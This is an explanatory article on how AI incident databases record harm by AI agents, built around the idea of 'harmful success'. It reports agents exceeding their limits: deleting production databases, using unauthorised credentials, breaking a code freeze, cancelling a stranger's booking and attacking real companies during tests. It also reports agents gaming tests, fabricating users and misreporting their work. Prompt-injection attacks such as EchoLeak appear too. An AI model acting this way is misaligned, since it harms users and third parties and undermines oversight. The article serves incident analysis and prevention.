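# Incident databases for AI agents that did what they were told and caused harm

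## How can an AI agent succeed at its task and still cause harm?

An AI incident database records events in which artificial intelligence systems caused harm. Researchers, regulators and companies consult it to learn what went wrong and prevent a repeat. This approach is simplest when something broke, and harder to apply to AI agents, which can do what they are told and still leave people worse off.

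Suppose a company's written rule defines an account as unused if nobody has signed in for 180 days, and an administrator tells an AI agent to delete all unused computer accounts. The agent finds 212 accounts that fit the definition, deletes them and reports that the work is done. One belonged to an employee on long sick leave, whose files were deleted too. A payment program used another every month, but it connected with a stored key, which was never recorded as a sign-in. On the first of the next month, the company's suppliers go unpaid. Every account the agent deleted was unused under the rule, and the harm involved no software crash or break-in.

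Here, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by acting through tools, accounts or other software. A tool is a program the agent can use, such as a web browser or the company's account directory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition and treats autonomy as a matter of degree, since the same system may wait for approval at every step in one company and run unattended in another. Permissions determine what the agent can open, change or delete. The agent's authority consists of these permissions, its credentials (passwords and keys) and any approvals that people have granted.

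The developer is the organisation that built the system, and the deployer is the person or organisation that put it to use, here the company with the untidy accounts. Usage varies, however. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, a "developer" is a customer who builds on those models and is often the deployer.

### Incidents, hazards and malfunctions

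An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a more exact definition, which Perset and Aranda (2024) set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. It covers any event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

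- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Financial loss counts as harm to property, so the unpaid suppliers could qualify. The system doesn't have to malfunction, because "use" is another of the three routes to harm. Perset and Aranda say that "use" includes misuse and use for unintended purposes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD kept the same definition for its 2025 common reporting framework.

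The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could readily have caused harm but did not. If the administrator had noticed the payment account among the deletions and restored it on the last day of the month, the deletion would have been a near miss for the suppliers. Some databases count near misses as incidents, which makes their totals hard to compare with those of other databases.

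A system malfunctions when it does something other than what its makers designed it to do or its users told it to do. At first sight, the agent in the example acted as designed and as instructed.

### Three comparisons

An AI agent can carry out its instruction, stay within its permissions, and still cause harm. A working label for such a case is "harmful success." To decide whether a case fits, an investigator has to check whether the action matched the instruction, whether the agent had the authority to take it, and whether the result matched what people wanted or were owed.

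Comparing the agent's actions with the instruction tests instruction fidelity, which is how closely the actions match the instruction as a competent reader would understand it. All 212 deletions match the written rule, but it is harder to judge whether they match a competent reader's understanding of it, as discussed below.

An agent may have the technical access to do something without being authorised to do it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) test this distinction in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Agents in their simulated workplaces are able to take forbidden actions, and each task comes with an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one task, the user wants a programming error diagnosed and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent publishes sensitive code there through the user's account, then returns the correct fix. This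 case is not a harmful success because the agent exceeded its authority, even though it finished the task.

Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. The tasks were based on 44 real cases of overreach and pressured agents to repeat them, so this is not an estimate for ordinary work. It is still good evidence that completing a task does not show that an agent stayed within its authorisation.

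The account-deleting agent would probably pass this test. It met the completion criteria, and it did nothing forbidden unless somebody had listed the payment account as off limits. The damage appears only in the result, where the investigator has two groups of people to consider. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes the people on whose behalf the model acts from third parties whose interests it should also weigh. The administrator belongs to the first group and the suppliers to the second.

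An agent can do what a company asks and still cause harm when the company's interests conflict with its customers'. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which includes a taxonomy of harm by agents, gives the example of a customer-retention agent told to reduce churn, the rate at which customers leave. Such an agent might make it tiresome to cancel, which would reduce churn as the company asked but harm its customers.

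Variants of the account story show how harmful success differs from its neighbours.

| Kind of case | What happens | Instruction followed? | Within authority? | Result the instructing person wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful success | The agent deletes every account that meets the rule, including the payment account | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Malfunction | A date error leads the agent to delete accounts that people used last week | No | Possibly | No |
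| Misuse | An administrator with a grudge has the agent delete colleagues' accounts | Yes | Within its permissions | Yes, harm was the aim |
| Attack on the agent | An outsider hides text in a profile field, and the agent follows it and deletes the security team's accounts | No, the outsider's text displaced it | No | No |
| Disobedience | The agent has orders to list the accounts and wait, and deletes them anyway | No | No | No |

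In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal confidential data. The assistant was following an instruction, but from someone who had no authority to give it.

Disobedience is technically a malfunction, but it deserves its own name because the software may run without error and the agent may even state the rule it is breaking. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports purchasing agents that weighed a company rule about certified vendors against the money they could save, and openly rationalised their violations. Two well-known cases from 2025 are similar. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. According to Wang and colleagues,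 Amazon's Kiro had the credentials for what it did, because it inherited an engineer's elevated access, but it bypassed a two-person sign-off.

### How much common sense to expect

An agent can follow an instruction exactly and still defeat its obvious purpose. The company wanted to remove accounts that nobody needed, and the rule about sign-ins was a rough way to identify them. Suppose the payment account was named "supplier-payments" and its log showed activity every month. A competent human administrator would have asked before removing it, and many people would say the agent had misunderstood its job. If the account had instead been given a meaningless name and the agent had been unable to open its log, common sense would not have prevented the harm to the suppliers.

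Under a strict definition of harmful success, the agent must have met both the letter of the instruction and its evident purpose, as far as a competent reader could infer that purpose from what the agent could see. Under a loose definition, meeting the letter is enough. The account with the meaningless name is a harmful success under both definitions, but the plainly named one qualifies only under the loose definition. Both definitions apply from here on, because every strict case is also a loose case but not the reverse, so the count of cases can be much lower under the strict definition.

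Developers' published standards tend to be strict. In its 2025 text, OpenAI asks models to respect the letter and the spirit of instructions. If an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files, OpenAI classes this as misunderstanding the task, which it treats separately from errors of execution. In a more demanding example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete promotional emails from the past six months. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant simply starts doing so. The assistant should propose showing the user the list first and archiving the emails rather than deleting them. By that standard, the agent that deleted 212 accounts without showing anybody the list fell short even if every name on it was meaningless.

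The same text has a separate category for harm that comes from "simply following" instructions. Its examples are self-harm and violence, where the danger is visible in the request itself. They don't cover harmful success that starts with a request that looks safe, such as an order to delete unused accounts.

Askell and colleagues want agents to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Under these standards, an agent may use common sense to pause, ask or choose a reversible step, but not to do more than the user agreed to. OpenAI's 2025 text rules out actions outside the agreed scope even when they seem to be in the user's interest.

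Researchers who test agents have made similar choices. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) defines an unsafe "unintended behavior" as one that departs from what the user intended even though the instruction was harmless and nobody interfered, and it asks annotators to judge what the user could reasonably have expected. *Just Do It!?* (2025) uses the term "blind goal-directedness" for pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible or safe. Nine models that were at the frontier in October 2025 showed high rates of this on the paper's 90 tasks, and prompting them to reflect helped only a little. Either definition would count many loose-reading cases as failures of the agent.

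The literal wording of instructions is hard to rely on because it is often imprecise. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 14,902 candidate instructions from context files, the standing notes that programmers leave for coding agents. Only 58.6% were both explicit and actionable. One-off orders may be clearer or vaguer than these notes for software projects, but the agent evidently has to supply part of the meaning quite often.

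The level of common sense people expect from an agent also changes. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that models increasingly need to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old. Even so, people may come to call something a malfunction that they would have accepted as a success from an earlier, simpler agent. A published standard at least gives them something fixed to judge against. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a public target helps people tell a bug from a feature, but concedes that its models do not yet fully meet the target.

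AI researchers use the older term "specification gaming" for some of these cases, in which an agent meets a stated goal in a way that its author did not want. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that planned to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code, and Askell and colleagues warn against writing code that recognises particular tests and passes only those. Such cases can satisfy the loose reading but not the strict one. Specification gaming only partly overlaps with harmful success, however. The account-deleting agent, for example, took no shortcut and applied a faulty rule as the company had set it out.

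### What the distinction changes for prevention

If an agent malfunctions, for example by misreading dates, the developer or the deployer can find the error, correct it and test the result. A harmful success in the strict sense may involve no error in the agent, so the remedy is to change the instruction, the permissions or the setting. The company could exempt accounts that programs use, let the agent disable accounts but not delete them, or have it send every department the list of accounts a week before it deletes them.

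Ezell and colleagues' framework allows for such remedies because it lists contextual factors as causes of incidents, alongside flaws in the system itself. These factors include unclear task definitions and access to more tools than the task needs. Wang and colleagues reach a compatible result from 695 documented incidents. They find that what a person can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends heavily on how the deployer has set it up, and that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different setups.

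*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) attributes agents' compliance to deployment practice rather than model capability. Its experiment gives an agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager the same tools under two job descriptions. The first limits the agent to sending quarterly performance emails to existing professional clients who have consented to marketing, using only approved data fields. The second tells it to help with client communications and quarterly reporting. An agent that emails the wrong client breaks a limit under the first description but may not violate any instruction under the second.

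The remedies can overlap. A more cautious agent might have asked about the 212 accounts, which would have protected the suppliers just as well as a better rule. Zhang and colleagues found that agents which consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, although this is a correlation and does not cover harm caused within an agent's authorisation. Category names can also mislead investigators about where the fault lies. *Who Owns This Agent?* lists goal misinterpretation and similar problems under "agent-side failures", but traces them to a well-meaning operator who specified, configured or scoped the agent badly.

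A developer can send a repaired model to every customer, but when a company corrects its own deletion rule, other companies with the same rule will hear of the correction only if somebody records the case.

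## Which recorded cases come closest?

The company with the 212 deleted accounts is invented. Real cases are messier, because the people involved seldom publish the full instruction or the agent's log, and because the agent often made a mistake of its own along the way. Many of the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve lost data, and they are usually public because the person who lost the data wrote about it.

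### A test address that led to live data

In July 2026 the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to generate seed data, which is made-up content for trying out a program on one's own machine. According to *Incident 1672* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, the agent ran the project's test suite and then began a clean-up that emptied the users table and the tables linked to it. This would have been harmless on a test database, but the address listed for the test database led to the production database, the live one the software depends on.

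Lemos announced the loss on X. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot of the model's message that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". The apology is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a model can produce one after any bad result, and the mislabelled address explains more.

Lemos asked for data, not a test run, but programmers who write seed data often run the tests to see whether it works, so the case probably passes the loose reading. It is borderline on the strict reading, which also considers the instruction's evident purpose. Engineers run test suites every day without checking where the test address leads, but Lemos wanted *local* testing and the address belonged to Neon, an online database service, so an attentive engineer might have noticed the mismatch.

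OpenAI would probably call it a failure. Two weeks before the release, the company published a system card, a document that describes a model's testing. In it, OpenAI attributed misaligned behaviour in coding partly to over-eagerness and partly to an assumption that any action is allowed unless somebody has clearly forbidden it, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that, according to the card, Sol was also more prone than GPT-5.5 to do things nobody had requested.

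### Permitted work on the wrong target

Two weeks after Lemos's loss, a Reddit user reported a similar one. A coding agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the schema (table structure) of a personal project, and the developer had given it access to the live database. The agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare versions of the schema, which Prisma does using a "shadow" database that it can wipe. The command named the live database as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

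If the agent chose that address itself, it made a mistake a competent engineer should avoid, because a scratch database exists to be wiped. If the address was already in the developer's settings, the case looks more like Lemos's. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), an article by Prisma's own staff, calls such losses in general "tool failures" rather than agent failures. The article promotes a new version of Prisma, but it also concedes that the old design left users one keystroke from losing their data. Prisma now refuses the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a human consents. This check only helps if the tool recognises the command as destructive, and the command that wiped the developer's 22 tables was nominally a comparison.

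In September 2026 another Reddit user described an agent that deleted about 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The user had authorised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair isolated copies of software for analysing stock options. The copies contained directory junctions, which are folders that redirect to other folders, and a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent had started) followed them into the live project. It also destroyed the stored history from which the user could have restored the files. According to the AI Incident Database, nobody has independently verified the account. If it is accurate, the agent acted only on what it took to be the copies, so the case arguably fits the loose reading. The strict reading is harder to meet, because a careful engineer checks for links before deleting a tree of folders.

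Alexey Grigorev was watching when his agent destroyed the wrong infrastructure. He runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) gives his timeline of the incident. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it has created in a state file. Against the agent's advice, Grigorev had put both sites under one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one.

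Without its list, Terraform treated the cloud as empty and started building everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates. He then fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison, but the agent replaced the current one with it. The agent then said it would finish with "terraform destroy", which removes everything on the list, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run. The list now described the course platform, so the command removed the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups.

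The platform stayed down for about 24 hours, until Amazon's support staff restored a backup that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account. The faster support added about 10% to his cloud costs. He writes that the incident was his fault, because he had never fully tested his backups and had let the agent run commands he should have reviewed. He could certainly have prevented it, but his instruction covered only duplicates, and the agent destroyed the originals. The case therefore doesn't fit even the loose reading, unless his silence when the agent announced the command counts as a new instruction.

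### Actions that nobody ordered

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, described its data loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the service, when a credential didn't match. The agent searched for another, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The volume held the production data and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the credential to manage web domains, without realising that it could also be used to delete volumes.

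The next morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane published about 30 hours after the deletion, before the outcome was known, when his newest usable backup was three months old. Railway restored the data within days, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request directly, the deletion was immediate and could not be undone. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests. Crane writes that every Railway credential has full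 powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but concedes that Railway had not made the choice obvious.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the safety rules it had broken, and he took his post's title from that list. The agent had been working on something else and decided on its own to make the deletion, which it had the access but not the authorisation to do. The case therefore fails both readings, regardless of how the agent explained itself.

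A much smaller case from 2025 doesn't qualify, for the same reason. Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on groceries through Instacart. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists the purchase as an unauthorised transaction that went through despite a safety protocol. Operator had to ask before paying and didn't, so it would have exceeded its authority even if the groceries had been exactly what Fowler wanted.

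In the Replit case of July 2025, the agent broke explicit orders. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent more than a week building a prototype with Replit's coding agent. He had written his main constraints in capital letters and declared a freeze on changes. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives, made up 4,000 users, and told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. But Lemkin recovered it by hand, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit then separated its customers' development databases from their production databases and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. A similar separation might also have saved Lemos's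 data, although his agent had broken no explicit order.

Huang describes two related failures. Amazon's coding tool, mentioned in the previous section for bypassing a two-person sign-off, caused a 13-hour outage when it decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent kept deleting messages while she sent stop commands from her phone. An investigator who saw only the instructions still in the agent's memory might conclude that it had obeyed, so an incident record needs to include the original instruction.

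The deletion that the investor Matt Shumer reported on 10 July 2026 was a malfunction. He was running OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in a high-autonomy mode with full access to his Mac. During a clean-up task, a sub-agent got a folder's address wrong in a delete command and erased most of his personal files before he could stop it. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, as explaining that in most of the handful of reports the company investigated, the model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that holds the home folder's address, then deleted the home folder by mistake. Users had also switched off the protections that confine the agent or review its riskier actions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that Sottiaux said OpenAI doesn't want this behaviour even when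 those protections are off.

News reports grouped Shumer's case with Lemos's because the same model lost people's data in the same week. But Sottiaux's explanation doesn't fit Lemos's case. The command in Shumer's case contained the wrong address, while the one in Lemos's used the address the project supplied.

### Simulated targets that were real

Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The AI Incident Database has summaries of three, all from tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, an AI security company:

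- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched that of its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and entered a real company's application.

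*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) classed the behaviour as misaligned. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though they hadn't tried to hide what they did. Anthropic was investigating models it had developed and deployed itself, which would normally be a reason for caution, but it is hard to see how this finding served its interests, because it would also have been responsible for a badly configured test.

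The classification is still open to dispute. A good simulation is supposed to look real, so signs that a target is real are poor evidence that the simulation has ended. Opus 4.7 attacked the address in its instructions, and a human tester with the same briefing might have started on the same target. On the loose reading, its runs could count as harmful successes. On the strict reading they don't, because in four runs the model kept attacking after it had recognised that the target was probably real. The research model stopped once it recognised this, but by then it had gone well beyond its assigned target.

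The word "authority" is also ambiguous in these cases. Anthropic could authorise an attack on its own test machines, but not on a stranger's company. If authority means only permission from whoever gives the instruction, the models could treat the attack as authorised. But if the system's owner must also give permission, the models never had authority, and no instruction could have made the attack legitimate. The second meaning is better for harm to outsiders, because otherwise a user could grant an agent rights that the user doesn't have.

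### Harm to people outside the arrangement

Ownership matters in the same way in an Australian case. Andrew Bird, who works in the AI industry, asked an agent to book popular classes at his gym, using the assistant software OpenClaw running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found it could book classes well beyond the gym's normal limit. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It found that the booking system let it cancel other members' reservations, tried this on the person in first place, and reported that Bird was now third (Schneier 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*). Bird asked it to undo the change, but the agent replied that it couldn't add the person back, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

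*Incident 1642* (2026) in the AI Incident Database dates the event to 30 April 2026. Bird described it himself in a blog post, and the Australian broadcaster ABC reported it on 10 August. The database does not name the member who lost a place.

Accounts of the case disagree about the instruction. The ABC report, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*, describes removing the other member as "something it was not asked to do". The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, saw the removal as a way to achieve the requested task that the user had neither intended nor explicitly approved, and ASD (2026) compares it to specification gaming. Bird's wording supports either view, since he asked whether something was possible and trying it is one way to find out. The agent more clearly lacked authority. The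 gym's software failed to check who was cancelling a reservation, but that did not give the agent permission, and Bird himself had no right to cancel a stranger's place, so the case fails both readings.

Of these cases, this one still comes closest to one in which the user benefits and someone else is harmed. Bird moved up the list, and OODA Loop reprints his comment on the agent: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." But he was alarmed enough to ask for a reversal and then publish an account of it. A satisfied user might have done neither, and then the other gym member would probably have had no way to learn that an agent was responsible.

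Another agent, known as MJ Rathbun, published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, after the project closed a code change the agent had proposed. The AI Incident Database lists the agent's deployer as unknown. Without the deployer, nobody can recover the instruction or tell whether the agent disobeyed it, was misused, or did roughly what its owner had in mind.

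None of these cases involves an agent that stayed within its authority, satisfied its user and harmed a stranger. Such cases could easily arise when agents overload websites with requests, flood an institution with submissions or set prices. Accounts by people who lost their own data can't show how common such cases are.

### Passwords in a settings file

The best candidate for the strict reading is a leak of passwords and keys through a routine feature of Claude Code. Claude Code asks its user to approve certain commands and can store an approval for reuse in a settings file within the project. Some approved commands contained passwords or keys, so the settings files did too, and some of those files became public along with the developers' code. According to the AI Incident Database, researchers reported in November 2026 that they had found 31,088 distinct secrets in such files on the code-sharing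 site GitHub, of which 5,343 still worked when detected.

The tool remembered an approval, as its users asked, and its authority to do so isn't in question. The harm came only when the files became public. A critic could call this a design flaw rather than a harmful success, because a competent assistant would not write a password into a file that people might share, and Anthropic could have designed the feature to leave secrets out. A working key in public view is a serious exposure, but if nobody used it, the event may be closer to a near miss than to actual harm. It is also unclear whether the event counts as an agent's "action", since saving an approval is a feature of the product and not a step the model chose.

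### How the cases compare

| Case | Who bore the harm | How it became public | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemos's database | Lemos | His posts on X | Probably | Borderline |
| Prisma tables | The developer | Reddit user's report | Arguable | Unlikely |
| 48,218 files | The user | Reddit user's report | Arguable | Unlikely |
| DataTalks.Club | Grigorev and his students | His newsletter | No, unless silence is consent | No |
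| PocketOS | The company, rental firms and their customers | Founder's post | No | No |
| Operator purchase | Fowler | Database entry names the user | No | No |
| Anthropic's tests | Outside companies | Anthropic's disclosure | Arguable for Opus 4.7 | No |
| Gym waiting list | Another member | User's blog, then ABC | No, for lack of authority | No |
| Saved passwords | Developers and organisations | Researchers' search | Yes | Borderline |
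| *Contrast:* Replit | Lemkin | Lemkin's public account | No | No |
| *Contrast:* Shumer's files | Shumer | His post on X | No | No |

Leaving out the two contrasts, none of the nine entries clearly passes the strict reading, and two are borderline. On the loose reading, two pass or probably pass, and three more are arguable. These are well-publicised cases and not a random sample, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often harmful success occurs. But clear-cut cases like the invented example are hard to find among the best-known ones.

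False assumptions about the setting recur most often. Lemos's agent treated a live database as a test database, and the agents in the Prisma and 48,218-file cases made a similar mistake. Grigorev's agent used a list of live infrastructure to delete duplicates. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and Anthropic's models acted on real companies after their testers had described a simulation. In each case, broad permissions gave the agent access to something valuable.

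Missing confirmation matters too, but the DataTalks.Club case suggests that asking for it may not be enough. Grigorev saw the agent announce the destructive command and thought it sensible, so a box asking him to confirm might have changed nothing. According to Huang, this can happen because people authorise a task, software checks individual operations, and the harm appears only in the outcome. A log could record 47 approvals without recording what they led to. A confirmation request would have to state the consequence, for example that the command will remove the live course database and all its backups.

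Several remedies changed the system around the agent, even where the agent was plainly at fault. Replit separated its databases, Grigorev took back the right to run Terraform commands, and Railway delayed every deletion by 48 hours. That delay protects a customer whether the agent misunderstood its instruction or followed it perfectly.

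## How do the existing databases find and record incidents?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has records of Lemos's emptied tables, the Prisma loss and the gym waiting list because people described them in public and an editor accepted the accounts. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) instead uses software to pick cases out of the news. The AIAAIC Repository relies on curators, as the AIID does, but also covers controversies. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AIID and adds its own labels. These four cover AI in general, while a few newer collections, such as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), cover only agents.

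### The AI Incident Database

The AIID, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, opened to the public in late 2020. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that the database was modelled on aviation's accident records and on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a list that gives every publicly known software flaw a number anyone can cite. The AIID also numbers its incidents so that anyone can cite them.

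Anyone can submit a case. Editors admit it if it describes an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". The harm need only be alleged because the editors record what public sources claim without judging whether it is true.

The AI Incident Database held slightly more than 400 incidents in December 2022. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 additions from May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618. By mid-November, the database's front page showed Incident 1828. There may be slightly fewer live records than that, since editors retire an incident's number when they merge duplicates.

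### One case, from post to record

Lemos's case can show how an incident is admitted to a database. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the current rules in version 2 of their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, dated 1 October. An editor following those rules would treat the case as described below, though the actual treatment may have been different.

The editor first enters a source as a report. Lemos's post on X could be one report, and a news article about it another. The editor stores the complete text with its title, author, date and web address, removing advertisements and menus but keeping the original wording. The editor must choose one report as the baseline for the record. Atherton and McGregor prefer a primary public document, such as a court filing or a company disclosure, followed by independent reporting, and they rank first-hand social media posts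 last. In Lemos's case the choice isn't obvious, because his posts are the direct evidence but an article is easier for someone new to the case to follow.

The editor then looks for an existing incident record, which is the database's own summary of an event. Editors add later articles, lawsuits and apologies to the record of the event they concern, without giving them new numbers. A "variant" of an incident must involve the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. Shumer's deleted files resemble Lemos's case, but the two losses had different causes, so under the rules they should probably have separate records with a link between them.

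If the event has no record yet, the editor asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event? Yes, an agent emptied the live users table of one software project in July 2026.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? Yes, GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact model can remain unknown if a source establishes that AI was involved.
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm? Yes, although this answer takes some working out.
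4. Was there harm or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience? Yes, Lemos lost production data.
5. Is the evidence adequate? Probably. At least one source must support the essential facts, and Lemos published a screenshot.

For the third question, editors use a "but-for" test, asking whether the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The agent in Lemos's project meets this test because it ran the software tests that emptied the tables that day. The mislabelled address could have misled anybody who ran them, so a human engineer might have emptied the same tables a month later, but an AI system doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. Atherton and McGregor state that calling a system "implicated" doesn't mean anybody has proved a technical defect, so an agent that did exactly what it was told can also meet the but-for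 test.

The test excludes events in which AI is only part of the background. If a company collects staff data for an AI programme and then exposes it through misconfigured access controls, the event is out of scope because the AI did not cause the exposure.

The harm threshold is fairly low. A corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation may meet it. A chatbot outage does not qualify, even if it draws thousands of complaints, unless it had a serious consequence such as interrupting emergency care.

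### Near harm and exclusions

An event can enter the AIID as a near harm only if the AI system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system stopped it. For example, if the connection to Lemos's live database had failed just before the agent's clean-up, he would have lost nothing, but the event could still have qualified.

Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which counts as a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked. By analogy, there would be no incident to record if an agent noticed the suspicious address and stopped.

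The boundary between an AI system and outside factors is harder to find for agents than for robots. The same guide defines an AI system broadly enough to include its tools, its human operators and the workflow around it. If Railway's 48-hour delay now saves a customer's data, one editor could call the delay an outside factor and record a near harm, while another could call it a safeguard that worked and probably record nothing.

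Editors also start from a presumption against several kinds of material:

- forecasts, thought experiments and general criticism of a product
- benchmark failures and errors that never leave a test or a private draft
- demonstrations of a security flaw that led to no harm or near harm
- routine downtime
- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or the intended use of some data
- totals that nobody can break down into identifiable events

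A source can overcome the presumption by documenting a concrete event that passes the five questions. For example, the AIID would normally exclude a test in which an agent attacks a fictional company, but it includes Anthropic's tests because the models reached real companies.

The AIID puts some of the material it excludes into a separate list of "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this category after a backlog of unsuitable submissions had built up. One of its examples is research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. An AIID issue is roughly what the OECD calls a hazard.

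### What the record contains

For each accepted event, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and chooses a date, preferably the date of the event. The record also has four tag fields, for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved. In Lemos's case, OpenAI would be the developer, Lemos would be both the deployer and a harmed party, and GPT-5.6 Sol would be the system. Editors add general tags alongside specific ones, such as "AI coding assistants" alongside the model's name, so that researchers can find comparable cases.

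"AI agent systems" is one of these general tags, and it applies only when the evidence shows that the system carried out several consequential steps through tools, permissions, delegated authority or other software. Access to a tool isn't enough, and neither is a vendor's use of the word "agent". Lemos's agent ran a test suite and then a clean-up that changed a live database, so it qualifies. The description should state which powers the agent had and used, such as deleting files or sending messages. The guide also offers misuse, failure and security as lenses for analysis, and more than one can apply to the same incident.

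Editors can't guess missing details. Incident 1828 concerns agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during evaluations by the testing firm Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI didn't name the models in its account because it hadn't independently verified which ones were involved. An editor who suspects a particular developer still has to leave the name out, but may be able to use a general tag.

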